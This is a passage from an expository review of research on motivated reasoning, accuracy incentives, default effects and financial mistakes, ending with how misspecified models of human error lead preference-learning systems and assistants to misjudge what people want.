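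The fifth experiment compared losses with gains among 600 participants. Half started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one pattern appeared, while the others started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the other pattern appeared, so both groups could end up with the same amounts. The loss group was 14 points more accurate on the pattern they hoped for than on the other, but the gain group was 5 points less accurate on it. The gain group may have been insuring themselves, because betting against the pattern they hoped for would win them the accuracy bonus when they missed the gain. Among people who described themselves as risk-takers, this reversal was small and could have been due to chance. The same motive would have reduced wishful thinking in the loss group, so it cannot explain that group's 14-point gap. Most earlier laboratory studies had promised people gains, which may be why they found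 so little wishful thinking.

### Effort, honesty and belief in politics

Paying for accuracy can change how hard a person works on an answer, whether she reports what she believes, and what she believes. The effect on reporting matters a good deal in political surveys, because people can use an unpaid answer to support their side. In an interview for PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), the political scientist Peterson gives the example of people reluctant to report that unemployment has fallen under the other party's president.

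Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Some people who gave answers that favored their party without payment may have known they were guessing. Peterson and Iyengar also paid people for accuracy, but let them look up the answers first and compared the results with the same people's web browsing. According to PoliSciData's *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-seeking Behavior*, they found that insincere answers inflated the gap, but that it persisted when people were paid and also appeared in what they read.

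Payments also reduced partisan bias in four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged news headlines. Half of the 16 headlines were true, and half appealed more to Democrats and half to Republicans. In the first experiment, unpaid people accepted 1.9 more headlines that suited their party than headlines that suited the other party. Offering up to a dollar for accuracy cut this gap by 31 per cent, to 1.3. The improvement came mainly from true headlines that suited the other party, which people accepted 52 per cent of the time with payment and 38 per cent without it. Payment did not make them noticeably better at rejecting false headlines.

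The headline experiments do not show which of the three things changed. People offered money spent slightly longer on each headline, so extra effort may have contributed. They may also have reported what they expected fact-checkers to say. In the fourth experiment, however, a short text about the value of accuracy, with a promise of feedback, raised acceptance of the other party's true headlines from 35 to 44 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for money. Guessing for money cannot explain that increase, but wanting to look accurate might.

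One experiment on gun laws tested whether people honestly report what they learn from data. Participants saw a table of data and learned only afterwards that a correct report of its result would earn money. *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) explains that this timing tests what people are willing to report, whereas a payment announced beforehand can also change what they learn. The late payment reduced the bias in people's reports, so some unpaid people had understood the unwelcome result but reported the welcome one. But those offered money showed more bias in judging the study's quality. They rated it 0.42 points more credible when they liked its result, compared with 0.08 points among unpaid people.

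In May 2021, Chung and colleagues told 3,050 Americans about the payment before showing them invented data on mask mandates and COVID-19 cases. Such data are hard to interpret. Suppose cases fell in 200 cities with a mandate and rose in 80, while they fell in 100 cities without one and rose in 20. Cases fell in a smaller share of the cities with a mandate (71 per cent) than of those without (83 per cent), even though 200 is the largest number. Half the participants saw the same numbers as the other half but with the headings switched, which reversed the correct answer.

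Offering $1 for the right answer had no effect on accuracy, which was about 42 per cent either way. If people had reversed all their answers, they would have been right about 58 per cent of the time, so the pooled answers fail NIAS whatever prior people had about masks. An information cost can explain why people guess, but not why they do worse than chance. They probably compared the raw counts, and trying harder with the wrong method does not help, as was also seen among the students in Nairobi.

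Unpaid participants were somewhat more accurate when the data suited their politics, but only if they took a numeracy test after the task rather than before it. Payment seemed to reduce this bias, but the reduction was not statistically clear. In an unplanned analysis, payment reduced the bias among conservatives and less numerate liberals but increased it among more numerate liberals. Looking only at average accuracy would miss these opposite effects, which still need to be confirmed in new data.

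Bonuses for accuracy also failed to reduce political bias in tests of pure logic. In *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023) asked people whether conclusions followed from two premises. In one example, the premises were that all enrichments to the United States are "vefs" and that all vefs are immigrants, and the conclusion was that all immigrants enrich the country. The conclusion does not follow, because some immigrants may not be vefs. Liberals were better at accepting valid liberal conclusions and rejecting invalid conservative ones, and conservatives did the reverse. Three of the four studies offered bonuses.

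This pattern may arise because partisans treat a plausible conclusion as a valid one, rather than because they want it to be true. What seems plausible to them depends on their politics. People make the same error when they have no stake in the answer. Whatever the logic, they accept the conclusion that all fires are hot more readily than the conclusion that all fires are cold. An information-cost model could treat plausibility as the default, but a bonus should then have made people rely on it less.

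### Whether ability helps

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave people the same difficult data, presented either as results for a skin-rash treatment or as results for a gun-control measure. Numerate people did much better than others on the skin-rash version. On gun control, answers split along political lines, and the split was no smaller among the numerate. This is evidence against the idea that motivated reasoning comes from the difficulty of thinking, since people who reason well should then be less prone to it.

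*Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a possible reason, which is that numerate people may use their skill only when their first impression of the data conflicts with their politics. In the invented figures above, a numerate supporter of mandates would notice the 200, like what it seemed to show, and stop. An equally numerate opponent would dislike it and work out the percentages. A less numerate opponent might dislike it just as much but not know how to check, so the gap between the two sides would be wider among people who are good with numbers. The bias would then increase as the data became easier to process.

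Later tests have had mixed results. Chung and colleagues report that Kahan and Peters found the same result in a new sample, while Baker and colleagues found that the bias depended on party but not on scientific literacy. Mérola and Hitt found that more scientifically literate people were more open to data from the other party. In Chung and colleagues' own predictions for unpaid people, accuracy was 4 points higher on welcome than on unwelcome data among the less numerate and 15 points higher among the more numerate. With payment, these gaps were −1 and 9 points. The difference between the numeracy groups was statistically clear only among paid people. These results give some support to Kahan and colleagues' claim, but the effect was smaller than theirs.

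Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, help explain the disagreement by separating accuracy from bias. They gave a difficult news quiz to large samples in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom, and measured education and abstract reasoning. More educated people and those with higher reasoning scores answered more accurately, even when the correct answer contradicted their views. But ability did not generally reduce motivated reasoning, measured as the difference in accuracy between questions whose correct answers suit a person's views and those whose correct answers contradict them. For example, if ability raised accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent when the correct answer was welcome and from 50 to 60 per cent when it was unwelcome, the difference would stay at 20 points.

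On questions about science and public health, the difference was larger among more educated people, and education did not seem to improve accuracy. The larger difference may be because more educated people held stronger opinions on this topic, not because they were better at defending them. People then saw an informative but fallible report of each correct answer and could change their own. They were less willing to give up answers that suited their views, so a lack of opposing information does not fully explain their original answers. On the science questions, people who scored higher on the reasoning test were more reluctant to give up such answers.

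Cefala and colleagues also suggest that people reason in a more motivated way about harder questions, much as wishful thinking was stronger for ambiguous patterns. Their model gives a simple reason. A correct answer that a person likes is worth 1 to her, and a correct answer that she dislikes is worth 1 − v. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand and her evidence, which is right with probability q, points to the unwelcome one. She will still give the welcome answer if

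1 − q > q(1 − v)

With v at 0.4, a person whose q is below 62.5 per cent sides with her own camp, while a better-informed person follows the evidence. Better information therefore reduces errors, as an information-cost model would predict, but v determines their direction. Because the model attaches the reward to the answer itself, the same formula would describe someone who believed the welcome answer and someone who gave it without believing it.

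### Good news or bad news

The same information can be good or bad news depending on how a person interprets it. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) studied this with 193 Purdue University students, using a task with no political content. Two carts, A and B, each held an urn X and an urn Y. A computer picked X or Y and, independently, one of the carts. The student saw one ball from the chosen urn and stated the probability that the urn was an X. In half of the experiment, X and Y paid the same amount, and in the other half X paid about 13 cents more. This payment did not depend on the student's answer, so it gave students a reason to hope for X but no reason to report a higher probability of it.

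In one problem, 70 per cent of the balls in cart A's urn X and 25 per cent of those in its urn Y were purple. In cart B, the shares were 35 and 85 per cent. If X and Y are equally likely and the ball is purple, the probability that it came from X is 74 per cent if the cart was A and 29 per cent if it was B. A Bayesian weighs both possibilities and estimates the probability of X at 49 per cent. Someone who instead assumes the ball came from the cart more likely to produce a purple ball will choose B, where the chance of purple is 60 per cent compared with 47.5 per cent in A, and will estimate the probability of X at 29 per cent.

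Qiao models a wish as a factor t, above 1, that makes any evidence seem likelier if X is true. For the person who picks one cart, cart A now seems to fit better than cart B when

0.70t + 0.25 > 0.35t + 0.85

or when t exceeds about 1.7. At t = 1.8 she switches carts and her belief in X jumps from 29 to 83 per cent, while the Bayesian's rises from 49 to only 63.

Qiao used students' answers when both urns paid the same to classify 132 of them as Bayesians, 33 as people who pick the best-fitting urn, and 28 as people who keep to the prior. When urn X paid more, the average reported belief in X rose by 1.7 percentage points. It rose by 8.4 points among those who picked one urn and by only 0.5 among the Bayesians, which could be chance. About a sixth of the students accounted for more than four-fifths of the total shift. The classification depends on assumptions about random error. When Qiao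 let the size of the errors differ between types, 63 students fell into the group that picked one urn, and their average shift was 4.9 points.

A single value of t, the strength of wishful thinking, cannot explain both groups' results. A t small enough to move the Bayesians by half a point would almost never make anyone switch carts, so the other group must have been more wishful as well as more prone to switch. Qiao's model also implies that the shift should be larger when the two carts fit the evidence almost equally well. The estimated shift was larger in those cases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

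Picking one cart takes less effort than weighing two, so a processing shortcut seems to have given the wish more influence here. The experiment did not vary the reward for accurate beliefs. If a higher reward led these students to weigh both carts, their answers should lean less towards X. If they kept picking one cart no matter how large the reward was, it would be hard to explain the shortcut as a way to save effort.

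## Evidence from households and markets

Outside the laboratory, people often have much more money at stake and years to correct a mistake. Researchers disagree about why some keep losing money anyway. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, trace such losses to frictions, which include search costs, switching costs and rational inattention, and to mental gaps, which include wrong beliefs and relevant facts that don't come to mind. A customer might keep an electricity tariff she knows is poor because she dreads the paperwork, which is a friction, or keep the same tariff because she doesn't know she can change supplier, which is a mental gap. Handel and Schwartzstein found that most highly cited studies of such losses presume one mechanism or lump several together.

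The presumption matters when a government wants to help. Suppose the best drug-insurance plan is worth $1,000 a year to a patient, the plan she gets by default is worth $700, and choosing takes effort worth $200. One patient has present bias, with b at 0.6, so the $300 she would gain feels like $180 and she puts off the effort. Another patient doesn't know that she can choose. The table shows what each ends up with, after subtracting any effort.

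| Policy | Patient who puts off choosing | Patient who doesn't know she can choose |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $700 | $700 |
| Halve the effort of choosing | $900 | $700 |
| Make the default plan worthless | $800 | $0 |
| Give her a default plan worth $950 | $950 | $950 |

A good default helps both patients, so the government doesn't need to know why they are passive. Handel and Schwartzstein make the same point about policies that steer people strongly towards better options. But the government does need to know the reason to predict what a simpler form would do. Some economists have recommended bad defaults, under certain conditions, to push people into choosing for themselves.

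### Drug plans assigned at random

Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, studied this choice in Medicare Part D, the American drug-insurance programme for older people. Low-income patients can join certain plans without paying a premium. If a plan's premium rises above the government subsidy, Medicare moves the members it had placed there to another premium-free plan, usually picked at random, unless they choose for themselves. These plans cost patients about the same but cover different drugs, so chance largely determines how much a patient loses by doing nothing.

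Patients whom Medicare assigned to the worst-fitting fifth of plans reduced their drug spending by 12.6 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for those assigned to other plans. Yet they were only about two percentage points more likely to choose a plan themselves, and more than nine in ten stayed in their assigned plan. They could have switched at the start of any month, and most could have returned to their old plan for a few dollars a month.

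Only a very large friction could explain this. Among the tenth of patients for whom the plans differed most, a bad assignment reduced drug spending by $1,112, while a good one hardly changed it. After a bad assignment, 7.6 per cent chose a plan for themselves, compared with 3.4 per cent after a good one. Returning to the old plan cost at most $72 a year. If patients value drugs at their price, 92.4 per cent of them must have had a friction above $1,040, 3.4 per cent almost none, and only 4.2 per cent something in between. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues consider this distribution implausible but cannot rule it out.

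One test used data on 32,852 patients whose plans had closed. If each patient's friction stayed the same over time, nearly all of them should have chosen both their old plan and their new one, or neither. But 26.5 per cent chose only one. Even among those who had chosen their old plan, only about a quarter chose their new one. Patients' attention seems to have varied for reasons that had little to do with the value of the plan, and some may not have known that they could switch.

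Drug spending is an imperfect measure of what patients lost, because some may have found a cheaper drug that worked as well. If all drugs of the same type were equally good, the average loss from reassignment would be 2.1 per cent instead of 6.4 per cent. Frictions that vary over time, such as bouts of fatigue, could also explain why people chose on one occasion and not another. But patients would have to be exhausted very often to ignore losses worth hundreds of dollars, and a government that relied on bad defaults to get them to choose would still do harm.

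### Sales taxes and credit cards

Shoppers' attention to sales tax responds to the amount of money involved. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018) had 2,998 people shop online for household products under taxes that varied in size and visibility. When the tax was easy to overlook, people reacted to their usual rate as if it were a quarter of its true size. Tripling the rate nearly doubled their attention. On a $10 item with a 7 per cent tax, they would ignore about 52 of the 70 cents. With the tax tripled to $2.10, they would ignore a smaller share, a little over half, but more money, at least $1.05.

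Morrison and Taubinsky (2019), in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, offered 1,545 Americans real purchases at three online stores, which charged no sales tax, the local rate or three times the local rate. Some people reacted too little to the tax and others too much, and higher stakes reduced both errors. A person might underreact by ignoring the tax, or overreact by adding 10 per cent to every price when the tax is 7 per cent. Either person has more reason to work out the right figure when the tax is larger, so an information-cost model with a different default for each person predicts that both errors will shrink as the stakes rise.

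These shoppers presumably knew that the tax existed and how to calculate it, so they could correct their mistakes with more effort. The experiments also asked them to make a purchase decision. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suggest that being asked to decide may make experiments exaggerate how much attention responds to stakes, since nobody asks Medicare patients to compare plans.

Credit-card holders decide every month how to divide their repayments between cards, and they don't seem to decide better when more money is at stake. In *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2018) used linked records for 1.4 million people in Britain. Someone with debts on two cards pays the least interest if she makes the minimum payment on both and puts everything else towards the card with the higher rate until she has cleared it. On average, people should have put 97.1 per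 cent of their payments above the minimum towards the higher-rate card. They put 51.5 per cent there, almost the same share as if they had ignored interest rates.

The interest rates on the two cards differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, but people split their payments no better when the gap exceeded 15 points or when they were repaying as much as £800 a month. They also didn't improve in the months after opening the more expensive card. Many seem to have split their payments in proportion to their balances. Someone who owes £2,000 on one card and £1,000 on the other, and has £300 to repay, would pay £200 and £100 whatever the interest rates. This rule accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in how people split their payments. People may use balances as a guide because card statements display them prominently.

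A modest friction could explain many of these mistakes. The average person with two cards would save £65 a year by moving debt to the cheaper one, so an effort worth about £5.40 a month would be enough to deter her. But a tenth of people with five cards could save £927 a year or more. The required friction also depends on whether people have to make the effort every month or only once, to learn the rule. Learning it once could benefit a person for life, so a one-off effort would have to be far larger to explain why she never learned it. Gathergood and colleagues decline to estimate the friction because they cannot tell from their data which kind it is.

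### Wealth, education and inheritance

Cardholders were not randomly assigned large or small debts. Gathergood and colleagues point out that when people err despite high stakes, this is evidence that a small friction does not explain their own errors, but people with small debts might still do better if their debts grew. It is also easy to wrongly conclude that higher stakes improve decisions by comparing wealthy people with others, because the two groups tend to differ in education, experience and ability as well as in how much they have at stake.

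Andersen, Mukherjee and Nielsen (2022), in *Stakes and mistakes*, report that 88 per cent of the least wealthy Danish investors held only Danish shares, compared with 16 per cent of the wealthiest. Danish shares make up less than 1 per cent of the world market, so holding nothing else is risky because it leaves investors poorly diversified. Larger stakes might have made the wealthy more careful, but this comparison cannot establish that, because the wealthy were also better educated and people who invest well are more likely to become wealthy.

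To separate these explanations, Andersen and colleagues followed people who inherited money after a parent's sudden death. An inheritance of a million kroner, about €134,000, reduced the proportion of investors who held only Danish shares by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 55 per cent, and increased the proportion who owned a mutual fund by the same amount. At that rate, it would take 87.6 million kroner to remove the preference for Danish shares, whereas 99 per cent of Danes have less than about 6 million in financial wealth. Even these small improvements came mostly from the investments people inherited, such as a parent's foreign shares, rather than from what they then bought or sold.

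Wealthy parents may pass on education and habits as well as large inheritances. Andersen and colleagues therefore studied heirs who received a larger share of the estate because an adult sibling had died before the parent. Compared with heirs to similar estates whose siblings were alive, these heirs again showed only a small improvement. Heirs with training in economics or finance responded slightly more to a large inheritance than others did. These results make it unlikely that stakes alone explain the difference between rich and poor investors, but the remaining mistakes could come from mental gaps or from very large frictions.

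One of the mistakes, the disposition effect, is related to loss aversion. Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. The size of the inheritance made no clear difference to this tendency. Andersen and colleagues also cite a study by Sui and Wang, who found stronger biases in investors' real accounts than in simulated accounts with less at stake. Information costs can't explain errors that grow with the stakes when nothing else changes, but real accounts also expose investors to the pain of losing real money.

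### Paying for help with attention

People who find attention costly can buy help, such as a reminder service or a simpler product. Rational inattention models usually assume that people know what attention costs them, so they should also know what such help is worth. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in three experiments.

Suppose someone earns r dollars for completing a task, and completes it with probability p₀ without a reminder and p₁ with one. If she already pays as much attention as is worthwhile in each case, an extra dollar of reward is worth about p₀ to her without the reminder and p₁ with it. The most she would pay for the reminder should therefore rise by

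p₁ − p₀

for each extra dollar of reward. A reminder may also annoy her, which lowers what she would pay at every reward, but the annoyance cancels out when researchers look only at the change.

In one experiment, 2,306 online workers could earn a bonus by returning to complete a survey between two days and six weeks later. Before learning their bonus and delay, they said how much they would pay for three reminder emails. In another experiment, 1,465 people judged whether a picture contained more correct or incorrect equations. They could pay to see 10 equations instead of 100, or to have 95 per cent of the equations be of the same type instead of 60 per cent. The table compares what participants should have paid for each extra dollar of reward with what they offered before they had much experience of the task.

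| Help offered | Increase in success (points) | Extra payment predicted | Extra payment offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders, bonus of $3 or $4 | 29 | 29¢ | 7¢ |
| Reminders, bonus of $11 or $12 | 16 | 16¢ | 2¢ |
| Fewer equations | 19 | 19¢ | 10¢ |
| A clearer majority | 26 | 26¢ | −1¢ |

Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people underestimated the effect of reminders by 84 per cent. Experience did not help in the equation task. In a second round, people offered only about 3 cents per extra dollar for either kind of help, and some had just received feedback on their results. Offers for the shorter task fell mainly among people who had learned that they did at least as well on the long version. They seem to have concluded too much from a few rounds in which the help happened not to matter.

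The remaining experiment enrolled 1,373 students and alumni in an eight-week online coding course and offered them a tool that put three 15-minute lessons in their calendars each week. Use of the tool rose when lessons paid more, apparently by less than it should have, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that people undervalued the tool.

The survey experiment also gives information-cost models some support. When the bonus was larger, more people completed the survey and reminders made less difference, as one would expect if people were already making an effort to remember. Attention therefore took effort, but people misjudged how much they needed help with it, a mental gap about a friction. A person who refuses to pay for a reminder may still benefit from one, so demand for reminders, like demand for commitment contracts, is a poor guide to who needs them.

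### Looking away from bad news

Some people avoid information they could get with almost no effort. Olafsson and Pagel (2017), in *The Ostrich in Us*, studied 11,699 users of an Icelandic service that displays all of a user's bank and card accounts in one place. Users could not make payments through it, so they logged in only to look at their accounts. On an average day, about 3 per cent of them logged in.

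People checked their accounts less often when they had less money than usual. They were nearly twice as likely to log in when their savings were in the highest tenth of their own range as when they were in the lowest, and about 50 per cent more likely when their current-account balance was high. Logins fell when the account went below zero, and fell further as the overdraft grew. These comparisons are within the same person over time and allow for monthly patterns, so the results are not simply due to differences between careful and careless people.

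Logging in takes the same effort whatever the balance, so an information cost can explain the pattern only if looking is less useful when money is short. Olafsson and Pagel argue that it should be more useful then, because a mistake does more damage to someone with little to fall back on. Suppose a login takes effort worth 50 cents and helps a user save $1 when her balance is high and $3 when it is low. She should look in both cases. If she looks only when her balance is high, she gives up a net $2.50 to avoid seeing the low balance, so seeing it must bother her by at least that much.

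People with low balances may look less because they already know the bad news or because they can do nothing about it. Inability to act fits the data poorly, because logins also fell as overdrafts grew among people who had savings they could have used to repay them. Prior knowledge is harder to rule out, since researchers could not observe what people already knew. But on paydays, when they had good news to see, people were 37 per cent more likely than usual to log in at least once and 62 per cent more likely to log in at least twice. Their wages had arrived before the first login, so they had little to learn from logging in again.

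Users may have checked some balances on their banks' websites instead. But logins to the service rose at the times of the month when people would also have had to visit those sites to pay bills, which suggests that visits to bank websites did not simply replace logins. Olafsson and Pagel found the same patterns in data from before the service had a smartphone app, so phone notifications cannot explain them.

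Other researchers have found similar behaviour where the stakes are higher. In work that Olafsson and Pagel cite, Karlsson and colleagues found that investors looked at their portfolios less after the stock market fell. People at risk of serious genetic conditions often avoid medical tests, even when the tests are free and the results could help them make better decisions.

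## What the wrong model predicts when circumstances change

A patient who puts off choosing a drug plan and a patient who doesn't know she can choose leave the same record, since both stay in the plan they were given. A reward learner that has only this record can fit either explanation. The choice of explanation starts to matter when the learner is used for counterfactual prediction, which means forecasting what someone would do if the stakes, time, information or options were different. It matters even more when an assistant acts on the learner's inferences.

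### Three explanations of one delay

Suppose a self-employed decorator does her accounts every month. Starting them early spoils an evening, which costs her 8, and spares her a rush later, which is worth 10. Putting them off counts as zero. She starts early in 40 per cent of months. Three learners watch her. Each knows that an early start costs her 8 and tries to estimate R, the later benefit. The log odds they have to explain are

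log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405

One learner uses the Boltzmann model, with its uniform default. Another assumes an information cost and a default policy of putting the work off 80 per cent of the time. The last assumes present bias, with b at 0.7 and logistic noise, which means applying the Boltzmann rule to the payoffs as they look to her that evening. Their equations are

Boltzmann: β(R − 8) = −0.405

Information cost: log(0.2/0.8) + β(R − 8) = −0.405

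Present bias: β(0.7R − 8) = −0.405

In the Boltzmann equation, R is below 8 for any positive β, so this learner concludes that the decorator would rather put the work off. With β at 0.405, it estimates R at 7. In the information-cost equation, the default contributes −1.386, so β(R − 8) must be 0.981, and R is above 8 for any positive β. A β of 0.49 gives the true value of 10. The present-bias learner also gets 10 if β is 0.405, because 0.7R is then 7.

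Now double the stakes, so that an early start costs 16 and brings 2R. The Boltzmann log odds double to −0.811, and so do the present-bias log odds. In the information-cost model only the payoff term doubles:

−1.386 + 2 × 0.981 = 0.575

Log odds of z correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 31 per cent for −0.811 and 64 per cent for 0.575.

Next, go back to the ordinary stakes and ask the decorator a week ahead. The spoiled evening and the later benefit are then both in the future, so b multiplies both of them, and the present-bias log odds become

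0.405 × 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 0.568

or 64 per cent. The other two models have no term for the date. If the default stays the same, they still predict 40 per cent.

| | Boltzmann | Information cost | Present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated later benefit | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Early starts observed | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Stakes doubled | 31% | 64% | 31% |
| Asked a week ahead | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| Both changes at once | 31% | 64% | 76% |

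Suppose the decorator is present-biased, and an analyst who distrusts the Boltzmann learner tests it by doubling the stakes. Early starts fall to 31 per cent, as the learner predicted, which reassures the analyst even though the learner is wrong about what the decorator wants. Asking the decorator a week ahead would expose the mistake, but it would not distinguish the Boltzmann model from the information-cost model. The analyst can separate all three explanations by making both changes together, but this takes a lot of data. With a one-in-twenty chance of error either way, distinguishing 31 per cent from 64 takes about 22 choices, while distinguishing 64 from 76 takes about 160, or more than 13 years of monthly accounts.

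If more time to think doubles β, all three models predict the same choices as when the stakes double.

An assistant with the wrong model can leave the decorator worse off than having no assistant. If she is present-biased, starting the accounts early gains her 2 by her own long-run view, and without help she gains an average of 0.8 a month. An assistant that uses the Boltzmann estimate puts off the accounts every month, so she gains nothing. If instead the later benefit is worth only 7 to her, an assistant that assumes present bias starts early every month and loses her 1 each time, when she would have lost an average of 0.4 by herself.

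A rise to 64 per cent at doubled stakes doesn't prove that the delay was an error either. The default works against starting early as strongly as a fixed penalty of 2.83 would. A decorator who had no default but hated opening the accounts, by 2.83 however large the job, would behave identically at every level of stakes, yet at the ordinary level she would be right to put the work off. More time to think does distinguish the two women. If β doubles, the woman with the default starts early 64 per cent of the time and the woman who hates the accounts 31 per cent, because more thought weakens the influence of a default but doesn't make an unpleasant task less unpleasant.

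Offers of commitment also do little to distinguish the explanations. With a fixed default, having both options is worth 0.59 to the decorator after processing costs, by the formula used for the diner with two dishes, so she would pay up to 1.41 to remove the option of delay. If she is present-biased, foresees what she will do and regards her random variation as error, she would pay up to 1.20. Only the Boltzmann learner predicts that she would pay nothing.

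### Learning the bias along with the preference

A designer who doesn't know which model is right can let the learner consider several at once. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built such a learner in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They were worried about cases like a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette, where a model might predict the smoking very well but still fail to identify what the smoker values.

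Their learner observes someone walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. It starts with a range of possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how noisily they choose and how steeply they discount the future. The value of an outcome at delay d is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), which produces preference reversals like those of present bias. Only some of the possible people foresee their reversals. After each walk, the learner updates the probability of each possible person by Bayes' rule.

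A person's route can give evidence about their preferences that their choice of meal does not. One walker heads straight for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Someone who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone to another branch nearer the start. Another walker takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop, which makes sense if she knows she would give in. In a set of three walks, a walker ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. A learner that allowed for time inconsistency assigned a probability of 0.59 to this walker preferring the café. A learner that did not allow for it inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

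Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is close to an even split. It suggests that people don't simply equate what someone chooses most with what she likes most, but it hardly shows that the learner was right. In another experiment, the judges did not know whether the walker had accurate beliefs, and they favoured plainer explanations over temptation, such as that she hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop, or had set out for a noodle shop and found it closed. The learner ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation fits these walks only if the two meals are worth nearly the same.

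A learner has less evidence about the decorator, because it observes only whether she started. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case in a 2017 essay on misspecification. A woman has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last. Finishing sooner is slightly better, so a fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. One learner assumes that she is rational apart from Boltzmann noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes on the ninth day, it infers that her choices are very noisy, and its estimate of how much she values the task returns almost to where it began. A second learner, which allows for steep discounting, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

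Improving a model's predictions doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. In another example from the essay, someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring jobs predicts 99 per cent of her days correctly, while one that includes the goal but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it may do worse. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the truer model would predict better if it were detailed enough. They answer that language researchers once expected this of models built on grammatical trees, but models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better.

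Noise also describes many ordinary errors poorly. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes he knew the opening hours infers that he likes the walk. It likewise infers that a woman who keeps forgetting her passwords wants to reset them.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that the difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable account of what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the decorator would only imitate her, starting the accounts early in 40 per cent of months. To do better than she does, an assistant needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to discard, which is why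 Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

The three learners illustrate Christiano's point. A full table would show which of the three models predicts best, because it would include her answers at doubled stakes and a week ahead. But if the present-bias model predicted best, the table would not show whether her plan or her choice on the evening is the mistake, so the designer would still have to decide whether b belongs in her utility. Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it could guide the design of a city. He also thinks cognitive science may show that the question has no well-defined answer.

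### When a changed plan is not a bias

The week-ahead question has its own weakness, because a person may learn something during the week. Suppose that an early start costs the decorator 11 on the 60 per cent of evenings when she is tired and 3.5 on the rest, so the average is still 8. A week ahead, she doesn't know how she will feel, so she expects to gain 2 and plans to start early every time. On the evening itself, she starts early only if she isn't tired, which is 40 per cent of the time. She departs from her plan even though she has no present bias. If someone held her to the plan, she would gain 2 a month, but if she decides each evening, she gains 6.5 in 40 per cent of months, or 2.6 a month on average.

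*Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows how widely this problem applies. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about a fifth chose one on the day. Strack and Taubinsky reproduce this pattern in an example where people have no time inconsistency. On a fifth of days, people feel so full that the healthy snack is better by 5, and on the other days the unhealthy one is better by 1. The healthy snack is therefore better by 0.2 on average, so ordering it in advance is sensible.

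Strack and Taubinsky take figures close to those from the Berkeley work experiment. A person plans to do half her work on the first date, but when the date comes she does 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The estimate of b depends on what she learns between the two decisions and on how steeply her effort cost rises. Strack and Taubinsky try 14 combinations of assumptions, all of which fit the figures exactly, and get values of b from 0.15 to 8.17. A value above 1 would mean that she gives extra weight to the future. They also prove that, when the options lie on a single scale and each person has one favourite point on it, a complete ranking made in advance can refute time consistency only if some pair of options always reverses order by the later date. Experiments rarely find such complete reversals. Adding data on who accepts commitment contracts doesn't solve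 the problem.

The Berkeley students may still have been time-inconsistent, but researchers can't infer this from their revised plans without assumptions about what the students learned. The published version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026), shows that researchers can identify time inconsistency when they can put a price on people's preferences. The earlier draft gives money far in the future as a suitable unit for these prices, provided that its value to the person doesn't change between the two decisions.

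The decorator's case shows how such a price could work. A week ahead, she would give up 2 in later money to start early, whether she is present-biased or just sometimes tired. If tiredness is the reason, then on the day she would give up 6.5 on good evenings and ask for 1 on bad ones, so on average she would still give up 2. If she is present-biased, she would ask for about 1.43 on the day, because starting early feels worse by 1 and later money counts for only 0.7 of its value. Her average price would therefore change from an amount she would give up to an amount she would ask for.

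A learner that sees only when people finish tasks is in a worse position. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) considers a person who has five chances to complete a task. She is time-consistent, so her true b is 1. Her payoff from completing the task varies between chances, with every value in a range equally likely. An analyst knows the mean and spread of these payoffs but has to guess the shape of their distribution. Assuming a normal distribution gives a b of about 0.82, and an extreme-value distribution gives about 0.56. The logistic distribution, which the decorator's present-bias learner assumes for its noise, gives about 0.76. Most of these wrong models fit so closely that an analyst with real data would have trouble noticing the error.

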